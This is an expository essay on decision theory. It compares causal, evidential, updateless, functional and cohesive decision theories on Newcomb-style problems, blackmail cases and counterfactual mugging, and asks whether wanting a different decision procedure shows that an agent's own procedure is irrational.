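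Soares and Fallenstein note in a footnote that the amount depends on how one draws the causal diagram. An agent that thinks it might be a simulation in the researcher's computer could see the patch as a way to prevent the release. As with Newcomb's predictor, this helps only if the researcher runs the code instead of proving a theorem about it, and only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.

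The successor that rewrote itself at 7 a.m. has the same weakness, even if the theft happens the following year. If the thief works from an archived copy of the original code, the 7 a.m. rewrite does not affect the prediction. So the date of a prediction matters less than which version of the code it is based on. For the same reason, a CDT agent would turn down a patch against Retro Blackmail if it were offered before any theft.

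### Evidential decision theory and bad news

EDT handles both of CDT's hard cases. On the copying timeline, an EDT agent at t=3 treats its own rewrite as conclusive evidence that its copy will do the same, so it becomes a cooperator if it isn't one already. In Retro Blackmail, it installs the patch if it can do so before learning whether the virus is out, because installing it is evidence that the researcher foresaw this and held back. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for reasons similar to CDT's, but the resemblance is loose, because an EDT agent changes its mind when it learns something rather than when facts pass out of its causal reach, as a CDT agent does.

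Yudkowsky gives an example called Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random, with even odds and without saying which. Chocolate Soda produces a desire for chocolate ice cream and Vanilla Soda a desire for vanilla, but the subject cannot detect the desire by introspection. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000. Each subject then chooses an ice cream, and those who choose vanilla get an extra $1,000. Of previous subjects who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk Chocolate Soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk Vanilla Soda. For a subject who has drunk the soda, EDT gives:

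V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

So an EDT agent eats chocolate. Before drinking, however, it would have paid up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla. The experimenters assign the sodas at random, so a commitment made in advance is no evidence of which soda the agent will get, and committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 while committing to chocolate is worth $500,000. A CDT agent prefers vanilla both before and after drinking.

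*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong post, denies that this makes EDT dynamically inconsistent. It argues that EDT would recommend committing to chocolate if all the subjects had committed in advance. That would be true if the 90% figures held for such subjects, but it is hard to see how they could, because a soda cannot influence a commitment someone made before drinking it.

A reader of *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* raises a more serious difficulty. If EDT recommends chocolate, every EDT agent eats chocolate, though only half of them drank Chocolate Soda. The choice of ice cream is therefore no evidence about the soda among EDT agents, and an EDT agent that knows this has no reason to give up the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the same point about a well-known puzzle in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking is evidence of the lesion only if the EDT agent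 lives among people who decide differently from it and doesn't know that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the puzzle.

Evidential Blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, doesn't depend on how other people choose. The agent has invested in a company that is rumoured to have a scandal. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance the rumours are true, in which case it will lose $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether they are true, and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains all this and asks for the money.

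An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses only $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and the policy is ruinous. An agent that would pay gets the message 99.6% of the time, whenever there is no scandal. An agent that would refuse gets it only when there is one:

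| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| **Would refuse** | 0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

Before the message arrives, the agent's willingness to pay is no evidence about the scandal, so EDT values refusing at $99.6 million more than paying. An EDT agent would therefore spend up to that amount to rewrite its code so that it refuses. A CDT agent refuses both before and after the message, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

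### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells thought EDT could avoid mistakes of this kind without being rewritten, provided the agent knows itself well enough. Suppose your little finger tickles exactly when the million is in Newcomb's opaque box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives no further evidence about the money, so under EDT you should take both boxes. Real people have no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires serves the same purpose. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

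Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument for an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Let A be the act of smoking, C the presence of the gene, S the cancer, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that the gene can influence a rational agent's choice only through its beliefs and desires. Given T, the gene therefore makes no difference to the probability of smoking:

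P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so given T, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the gene. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene, which gives:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

An agent that knows T can therefore smoke without learning anything new about its health, because it already learned the bad news when it noticed that it liked cigarettes. In Newcomb's problem, the same argument leads EDT to take both boxes.

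The argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's Soda, which stipulates that the drinker cannot detect the desire the soda produces. Lewis's objection was more general. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge never faces a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise agents who are moved by something besides their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell how strong these are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is demanding too, because agents must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. A program that can read its own code is presumably closer to Eells's ideal than a human is, though it may still not know what that code will output.

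Skyrms doubted that deliberation would bring even an ideal agent to the state Eells describes. He imagined an agent that assigns a probability to its eventually taking both boxes, and keeps shifting probability towards the act that currently has the higher expected utility. Let *d* be the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. Then:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

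So EDT favours one box as long as *d* is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that *d* shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent starts with a large *d* and moves towards one-boxing. As the agent grows surer, *d* falls to 0.001, where the two acts are equally good and deliberation stops. The agent is now almost certain to take one box, but still has what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that was nearly certain of two-boxing from the start ends up certain of it.

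Huttegger changes one assumption, letting *d* keep shrinking for as long as the agent reflects, however sure it is of its choice. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the million is 90% likely if it takes one box and 10% likely if it takes both, so *d* is 0.8. It leans towards one box at first, but *d* keeps falling, and once it drops below 0.001 the agent reverses and becomes certain that it will take both. Huttegger argues that if the acts look equally good but still carry evidence about the money, the agent has no reason to stop thinking.

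That is a fair criticism of Skyrms's stopping point, but Huttegger assumes that reflection gradually removes the correlation without showing that it must, and accepts that sometimes it won't. If an agent believes that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how it chooses, *d* can stay above 0.001 however long the agent reflects. Huttegger considers this an uncomfortable position because such an agent thinks that something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule is affecting its choice.

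EDT and CDT still disagree on some problems after the reflection that Huttegger models. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, where surviving is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. Let *a* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays, and *b* the probability if the traveller flees. Staying is worth 10*a* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*b*, so staying is better whenever *a* + *b* is above 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.99. Suppose reflection moves *a* and *b* towards each other by equal steps. Their sum remains 1, so the EDT agent decides to stay. The philosopher James Joyce's version of CDT instead recommends a random choice that sends the traveller to Aleppo with probability 0.474. Khan finds that EDT would agree only if reflection changed *a* and *b* in a very particular way, and nothing in the problem seems to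 favour it.

Soares and Fallenstein designed Evidential Blackmail to escape the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares use a later version, XOR Blackmail, in which the bad news is a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000 and the letter asks for $1,000. They hold that an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. In Eells's cases, a common cause links the act to the bad news by working through the agent's motives. In XOR Blackmail, the termites and the agent's motives have no common cause. They become linked only when the letter arrives, because the sender took both into account. An agent who is certain that the letter is true, and who thinks that either act is possible, must conclude that there are termites if and only if it refuses to pay.

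Eells could reply that an EDT agent would not pay if the sender's prediction rests entirely on the agent's motives and the agent knows those motives as well as the sender does. Suppose its motives show that it is disposed to pay. The letter then implies that there are no termites, so the agent can keep its $1,000 without learning anything worse. EDT therefore recommends refusing, which means the agent was not disposed to pay after all. If its motives instead show that it is disposed to refuse, the letter implies that there are termites, and paying would waste the money. The agent would pay only if its act provided evidence beyond what its motives provide, for example because the sender can foresee even its slips. This is Huttegger's exception again, and a predictor with such powers would also get an EDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. So XOR Blackmail defeats the tickle defence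 if the predictor is infallible about the act itself, but perhaps not if the predictor only knows the agent's motives.

Even where the defence succeeds, it does not make EDT reflectively consistent. An EDT agent that knows its motives this well no longer treats its choice as evidence about what its copy will do, so at t=3 it declines to become a cooperator and at t=4 it defects. It also turns down the patch in Retro Blackmail. So at t=1 it has the same reason as a CDT agent to rewrite itself, and it would build much the same successor.

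## Choosing a policy instead of an act

An EDT agent comes to want a different procedure because it drops good policies when it learns something, while a CDT agent comes to want one because it treats the choices of existing copies as fixed. To remove both reasons, a theory must have the agent choose a whole policy using the beliefs it had before observing anything, and treat that choice as determining every run and every prediction of its procedure.

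*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program with source code S that receives an input containing all its memories and observations and returns an output. Every program that runs S, or a logically equivalent procedure, on that input gets the same output. Dai treats the physical world as a program that contains S. The agent works out how the world would run under each possible output and returns the output with the best result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, the world runs S twice on the same input, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 if both copies cooperate with 1 if both defect, and cooperates.

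### Two versions of UDT

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks the act *a* with the highest value of

W(a) = Σ P(o | S(x) = a) · u(o)

As before, *x* is what the agent has observed and *o* runs over the possible outcomes. S(x) = a is the supposition that the agent's procedure answers *x* with *a*, and P is the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before any observation. Unlike EDT's formula, UDT 1.0's does not condition on *x* having occurred, so worlds in which the agent never observes *x* still count. The definition is circular, because S appears in the formula that determines what S does, but a program can refer to itself by the same trick that lets a quine print its own text.

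Dai noticed in 2010 that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of its choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these terms throughout, so one would expect it to press green twice.

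The two turns count as different observations because on the second turn the agent is told that it has already chosen. UDT 1.0 picks an act for one observation at a time, so the agent needs a probability *r* that it presses red on the other turn. If it treats the two choices as independent, red is worth 5*r* dollars and green is worth 10(1 − *r*), so it presses red when *r* exceeds 2/3. At *r* = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. An agent that uses this estimate on both turns presses red twice, as it expected, and gets $5. It would prefer a procedure that presses green twice, so UDT 1.0 is not reflectively consistent on this problem.

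If the agent were sure that its two choices would match, it would press green. But nothing in UDT 1.0 guarantees that it will be sure, and matching would be no help if the experimenter paid for two different colours. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, ranks policies instead:

W(f) = Σ P(o | S = f) · u(o)

Here *f* is a policy, and S = f is the supposition that the agent's procedure implements it. The agent first finds the best policy, then looks up what that policy prescribes for its observation. In the button case it compares four policies. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the other two are worth nothing. The agent therefore presses green both times, regardless of what it might have expected itself to do.

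Choosing a policy takes a much bigger search than choosing an act. A robot with 20 on-off sensors can receive 1,048,576 different observations. If it has only two acts, it has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 policies to compare. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible for a powerful agent to settle all its responses in one computation, so they also study UDT 1.0 on problems where its choices don't interfere with each other. They prove that, given suitable assumptions about fairness, neither version strictly prefers to modify itself.

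### Counterfactual mugging

UDT gives a different answer from both CDT and EDT to a problem that Nesov (2009) devised in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. In the version Demski and colleagues use, Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent learns that the coin has landed heads and must decide whether to pay.

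The policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 under the prior, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so UDT pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse because the coin has already landed and paying would only lose them $10. Nesov originally used $100 and $10,000, which give the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950. He also stipulated that the agent first hears of the game after the toss and will never meet Omega again, so it has had no chance to commit itself and has no reputation to protect.

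Both kinds of agent would have committed themselves to paying if someone had asked them early enough. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that "early enough" has a different meaning for each. An EDT agent agrees to pay at any time before it learns how the coin landed. A CDT agent agrees only before Omega has examined it, and refuses after that even if it doesn't yet know the result of the toss. (Either agent might pay after heads if it thought that it could be the simulated agent inside Omega's prediction.)

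A reader of Nesov's post compares paying Omega to repaying a neighbour who bought you a lottery ticket while you were out. Only two tickets were left, at $100 each, the prize was $10,000, and yours lost. Most people would repay the neighbour, even though they now know that the ticket was worthless. Another reader objects that you have a continuing relationship with your neighbour but not with Omega. A variation on the problem makes a better case for paying. Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives $100 to an agent that would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $90 for certain, and an agent that always refuses gains nothing. In the original problem, though, an agent that pays after seeing heads loses $10, and its only justification is that the policy was a good one.

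An agent using UDT may also carry out costly threats. Suppose Alice threatens to retaliate if Bob steals from her. A theft costs her $100, and retaliating would cost her another $300. Once Bob has stolen, under CDT she would let it go, so her threat is not credible in standard game theory. But suppose Bob is certain to steal from people who let it go and has a 10% chance of stealing from people who retaliate. The policy of retaliating then costs Alice $40 on average, and letting it go costs her $100, so under UDT she retaliates if he steals.

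### When UDT acts as if it had updated

An agent that never updates can still respond to what it observes, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards it for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those that remain. After a red first draw that is 4/9, the same probability an updating agent would state. The answer given after a red first draw affects the score only in worlds where the first draw was red, so the other worlds have no bearing on which answer is best.

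Demski and colleagues show how much this depends on the problem, using two versions of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. All biases are equally likely at the start, and Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would do if the final toss landed heads after the demonstration the agent actually saw. If *h* is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying is worth 100(1 − *h*) − 10*h*, which is positive when *h* is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, *h* is 9/10, so the agent pays. After ten, *h* is 11/12, so it refuses. An agent that updated on the demonstration and then chose a policy for the last toss would do the same.

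In Version B, if the coin lands tails, Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would pay, summed over every demonstration it might have seen. Take any one sequence of demonstration tosses, and let *w* be its prior probability. A policy of paying after that sequence raises the chance of the prize by *w* whenever the last toss lands tails, which is half the time. This is worth ½ × 100*w* = 50*w*. It costs at most 10*w*, since the agent sees that sequence only a fraction *w* of the time. So the agent pays even after a hundred heads in a row. (If Omega asked for $60 instead, the cost would be 60*hw*, and the agent would refuse once *h* exceeded 5/6.)

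The versions differ in which worlds the agent's answer affects. In Version A, its answer to one demonstration matters only in worlds with that demonstration, while in Version B it also matters in worlds where the agent saw something else.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory (FDT) on causal diagrams. They add to the diagram a node for the output of the agent's decision function, and put both the agent's act and any competent prediction of it downstream of this node. The agent then sets the node by hand:

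F(a) = Σ P(o | do(S(x) = a)) · u(o)

This is UDT 1.0 with Pearl's *do* operator in place of ordinary conditioning. It also picks one output for one input, so by itself it doesn't solve the button case. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, prefer a version that ranks policies.

In functional decision theory (FDT), two systems that compute the same function are linked by subjunctive dependence, even if neither affects the other. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. If one of them occasionally malfunctions, its display is still good evidence of what the other displays. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, an agent's act and a 99% accurate prediction of it both depend on the agent's decision function, so under FDT the agent takes one box.

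Under FDT, a merely statistical connection between an act and an outcome is not a reason for or against the act. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so under FDT the probability of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes, and smoking is better by $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that a rational agent could not consistently smoke and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a CDT agent, which would commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction, would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because that would do nothing to prevent cancer.

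UDT has no explicit rule for ignoring statistical connections and relies on the prior to contain only the right ones. FDT has one, but the theory needs a causal diagram that includes a mathematical function, and nobody has said in general how to draw one. A function that returns "one box" could not have returned anything else, so an agent considering a different output has to suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and that they present this as the main open question for FDT. According to Soares, Dai would rather find a method that conditions on probabilities for mathematical statements, without a causal diagram.

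### Policy choice without programs

Meacham arrived at policy choice at about the same time without any mention of source code. His cohesive decision theory ranks the same comprehensive strategies that he uses to test whether a rule recommends itself:

CoEU(s) = Σ c(w : s) · u(w)

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, and *c* and *u* are the agent's initial credences (degrees of belief) and initial utilities. In the evidential version, c(w : s) is the probability of *w* conditional on following strategy *s*. In the causal version, it is roughly the probability that following *s* would bring *w* about. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem, even if it has never made a plan or promise or thought about the problem before.

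The causal version shows why choosing policies is not enough. Meacham describes a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes before the agent is born. Causal cohesive decision theory prescribes the acts to which a CDT agent would have bound itself at the start, so it takes both boxes, as Son-of-CDT does with the 6 a.m. predictor. The evidential version takes one. It also takes one if both boxes are transparent, even when the agent can see that the box it takes is empty, because agents with that policy nearly always find it full. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive results. (The Bomb case raises the same worry with the agent's life at stake.)

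Another of these results concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. This is poor advice for someone who won't follow the rest of the strategy. The problem is smaller for a program whose later behaviour is certain to follow its code.

Meacham also sketches a global version meant to coordinate different agents. It ranks ways of assigning a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent then plays its part in the best assignment. This version can still leave twins defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each twin ranks the assignments by its own payoff, each prefers the one in which it defects and the other cooperates, so both defect and get 1. An FDT agent can't make this mistake against an exact copy, because it never supposes that one function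 gives two different outputs for the same input.

### A causal theory that takes one box

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, argues that CDT can recommend taking one box without appealing to policies or logical connections. He had been a two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that an account of rationality is poor if agents who follow it can only complain that irrational agents get the reward. The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem contains the act, the prediction and the money, but no causes of the act. Spohn adds the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. If this mental state also causes the prediction, then deciding to take one box makes it likely that the opaque box is full, without backward causation.

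Eells had drawn a similar diagram for his tickle defence, which leads to taking both boxes, but in his diagram some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision situation. The disagreement is about whether the predictor responds to the agent's deciding or to an earlier cause of it.

Spohn's diagram works best for the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner detects by midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. If you leave the decision until noon, you won't drink, because the scan is over and drinking can't affect whether you get the money. But if you decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider, that decision causes both a favourable scan and the drinking. The $10,000 outweighs the illness, so you should decide to drink.

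The diagram is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem if the agent first hears of the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn says that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, though he concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. It sounds less strange for a program, whose code settled its answer beforehand. But a predictor can read that code and prove what the program will output before the program runs on the problem, so the run in which it decides comes too late to cause the prediction. Spohn's theory recommends one-boxing here only if the code itself counts as the decision situation, whereas FDT recommends it anyway, because the run and the proof concern the same function.

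### What the theories leave undefined

None of these theories is complete enough to program. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates UDT in three pages and lists everything a designer would have to supply. The table compares the main gaps.

| | Beliefs used | Options compared | What changes with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UDT 1.0** | A prior that the designer supplies | Acts, for one observation | Whatever the agent's "mathematical intuition" indicates |
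| **UDT 1.1** | The same | Policies from a set that the designer supplies | The same |
| **FDT** | A prior and a diagram that the designer supplies | Outputs of the decision function, or policies | Whatever computes or predicts the function, by an unstated test |
| **Cohesive decision theory** | "Initial credences", open to several readings | Strategies for every decision problem | What those credences link to the strategy, by evidence or by causation |
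| **Spohn's theory** | The agent's present beliefs | Acts or courses of action | Whatever the agent thinks its decision situation causes |

The choice of prior can reverse a decision. A reader of Nesov's post imagines a box from which one of two beings will emerge, No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. No-mega rewards agents that would have refused to pay Omega, and Omega plays the usual game. If No-mega's reward is $100, a policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 100*p*, so paying is better when *p* is below 9/29, or about 0.31. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and Omega emerges. An agent refuses to pay if its prior dates from before the box opened, but pays if its prior dates from after the box opened and before the coin toss. UDT's formulas do not specify which prior to use.

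Meacham offers three readings of "initial credences": the first credences the agent ever had, a choice he finds arbitrary; the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence; and those with which an ideal subject in the agent's situation would begin. Demski and colleagues see a further difficulty for real programs, which may hold almost any beliefs about mathematics before they have had time to think. It would be unwise for a program to follow forever the policy that looked best by those early beliefs. The researchers would like such a program to act as if it had learned from its later calculations whenever that is to its advantage, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

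The choice also depends on which policies are considered. In Death in Damascus, a traveller facing an infallible Death dies under every policy that doesn't randomise, but can survive half the time by tossing a coin if Death cannot foresee the outcome. In problems like Satan's Apple, where no policy is best, Meacham permits any option that comes close enough to the upper limit. McAllister's version of UDT 1.1 considers only policies that the program may be implementing "for all it knows", so a program that knew too much about itself would have few policies to compare.

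The hardest gap to fill in UDT is how to determine which other processes change with the agent's choice. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition" that estimates how the world would run given each output, but does not specify how it works. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to examine Omega's prediction program and estimate how much more likely it is to predict payment if the agent does pay. If the difference in probability is *d*, paying gains ½ × 100*d* and costs ½ × 10, so the agent should pay only when *d* exceeds 0.1.

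An exact copy of the agent is an easy case, as is a program that differs only by an extra space. A comment on Dai's post describes a harder one. Two people each design an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging separately, then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. The commenter thinks both designers should make their AIs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if this means writing an exception into an otherwise updateless procedure. Without the exception, an AI would cooperate if it treated the other's choice as an output of its own procedure, and defect if it treated the two as separate. The AIs might use the same formula with different priors, or agree about every problem except this one, and neither UDT nor FDT specifies how similar they must be for their choices to count as outputs of the same procedure.

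## Whether wanting a different decision procedure shows a defect

A CDT agent that expects a visit from Newcomb's predictor would rather be a one-boxer. Many people conclude that CDT is wrong, but that doesn't follow from the wish alone. In full, the argument is:

1. The agent foresees a fair problem, in which payoffs depend only on what it decides or would decide.
2. Judging by its own procedure, the agent ranks another procedure higher for that problem.
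3. A rational procedure would never rank another above itself for a fair problem.
4. So the agent's procedure is not rational.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, and Yudkowsky goes no further in his 2010 paper. He says that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is "irrational". That conclusion also requires premises 1 and 3, and defenders of CDT have attacked both.

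### Rewards for irrationality

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper denied that two-boxers have done anything wrong. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, endorses their moral, which is that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. He says two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. On this view, the predictor resembles someone who pays a million dollars to people who believe that the sky is green. Acquiring that belief might be worthwhile, even though it would still be false.

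The predictor responds to a decision, not a belief, so the comparison is not quite right. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor punishes two-boxers whatever their reasons. It rewards irrationality only if one-boxing is irrational, which is what the argument was supposed to settle.

Such a problem can also arise without an eccentric predictor. In a case that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert. The traveller has no money to hand but promises to pay $100 on reaching home. The rescue would cost the driver $20. The driver cares only about money and can tell whether people will keep their word. A CDT agent in the traveller's position would not pay once it was home, so the driver leaves it in the desert. The driver just wants the $100 and is not trying to reward irrationality.

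The driver needn't be a perfect judge of character. If rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, being someone who would pay is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of rescue by more than 0.0001. Yudkowsky admits that the real-life version is not strictly fair, since how readily people blush may depend on how they reason as well as on what they will do.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the word "depends". A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. A defender of EDT can count evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents earn more in the long run on many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT. If payoffs may depend on what the agent would decide, as the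 definition in premise 1 allows, then Newcomb's problem is fair, but it becomes less obvious that a rational procedure must approve of itself on every fair problem.

Lewis concluded that one-boxers needn't even agree that a predictor could make irrational people rich. Suppose a predictor leaves the million only for people who will make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. If that choice were taking one box, one-boxers would nearly always find the million, so EDT would recommend taking one box. If it were taking both, two-boxers would nearly always find the million, so EDT would recommend taking both. If EDT ranked the choices equally, nobody would get the million, so EDT would recommend taking both for the extra $1,000. Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor can exist. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because each side can consistently keep its own view of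 what the one-boxers' wealth proves.

His proof covers only people who choose before they look in the opaque box. Gibbard and Harper describe a version in which subjects open that box first, then decide whether to take the visible $1,000 as well. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars, and 9,900 of those leave the $1,000. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it, so EDT agents can also foresee that following their theory will keep them poor. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to turn down $1,000 after finding the million, and inferred that one shouldn't judge a choice by whether the people who make it get rich.

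Yudkowsky replies that a choice may seem absurd because of the habits of thought under examination. He imagines Abby, whose brain has a bug that makes her take the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. No other choice feels sensible to her. Offered a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000, a 10% chance of $10 and an 8% chance of $100, she takes the 8% chance, because "eight" comes first. Without the nearly worthless chance of $10, she would have had three options and taken the 90% chance of $10,000, so the extra option costs her $8,992 on average. Abby can discover the bug by comparing the results of different rules, but not if she rejects every rule that leads to a choice she finds absurd. Intuitions still matter, because Abby has to rely on some of hers to correct the others.

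### Envying the options but not the choice

Joyce accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 3. *Decision theory and "winning"*, a LessWrong post, quotes a dialogue from his 1999 book in which Irene has taken one box and is rich, while Rachel has taken both and is not. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but Joyce writes that she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and Rachel chose between nothing and $1,000, so each could get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

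A two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* draws a similar distinction, concluding that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz reverses the taunt by imagining people who take two boxes only to get $10 more that day, and are given another $1,000 the next day for doing so. They become richer than the one-boxers, but not because they chose better, and the organisers could just as well have rewarded one-boxing.

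The LessWrong post compares Rachel to the gum-chewer with the gene for throat abscesses, who is unlucky but not irrational. The comparison seems weaker than Joyce needs, because the gum-chewer has no reason to want to decide differently, but the "type" that Rachel envies is only a matter of how Irene would choose. If the predictor is infallible, nobody can have Irene's options and choose as Rachel would. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that if everyone knows one strategy does better on average, it is rational to play it. Joyce can answer that the average is taken over people who had different options.

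In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) explains the disagreement by asking what an experiment should vary. Someone testing a drug varies the drug and controls for everything else that might affect the disease. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and keep the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory and let the prediction respond, theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more, even when the boxes are transparent. Both experiments measure causal effects. Premise 3 requires that the experiment on decision theories determine what is rational, but Joyce thinks the experiment on acts does.

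### Making oneself irrational

Parfit did not conclude from his desert case that it is rational to pay. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) holds that a disposition can be in our interests and rational to acquire, yet irrational to act on. One of his examples is a disposition to ignore threats. People who visibly ignore threats are poor targets, so it may be in our interests to become one of them. But if such a person later meets someone who really will carry out a deadly threat, ignoring it would still be suicidal, whatever the disposition's earlier benefits.

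Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows that an agent may be unable to acquire the disposition it wants. You are offered $1,000,000 for intending to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you then drink it. The contract rules out hypnosis, hired killers and other ways of forcing yourself. Kavka thinks that you could not form the intention, or only with extreme difficulty. He regards intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, and the money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. A program that can edit its own code has the kind of device that the contract forbids, because it can fix now what it will do tomorrow, whatever reasons it has then.

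The philosopher David Gauthier denies that reasons for adopting a plan can differ in this way from reasons for carrying it out. In his example from *Assure and Threaten* (1994), you and I are farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you believe that I will help you in return. I can't deceive you, I don't care about you, and I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida. If I always do what is best for me from now on, I won't return your help. You know this, so we each harvest alone.

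Gauthier considers an objector, possibly Parfit, who would tell the farmer to become convinced that returning the help is rational, though it isn't. To the objector, an act can come from a useful way of deliberating without being rational, just as a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier replies that beliefs are judged by whether they are true, but that acts have no comparable standard apart from good deliberation. He calls a way of deliberating rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, so it is rational for the farmer to return the help at the second harvest.

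McClennen, another defender of this view, studied games such as the following, which Yudkowsky reproduces without the descriptive labels. Row moves first, and the table gives Row's payoff first:

| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts Column** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row protects itself** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

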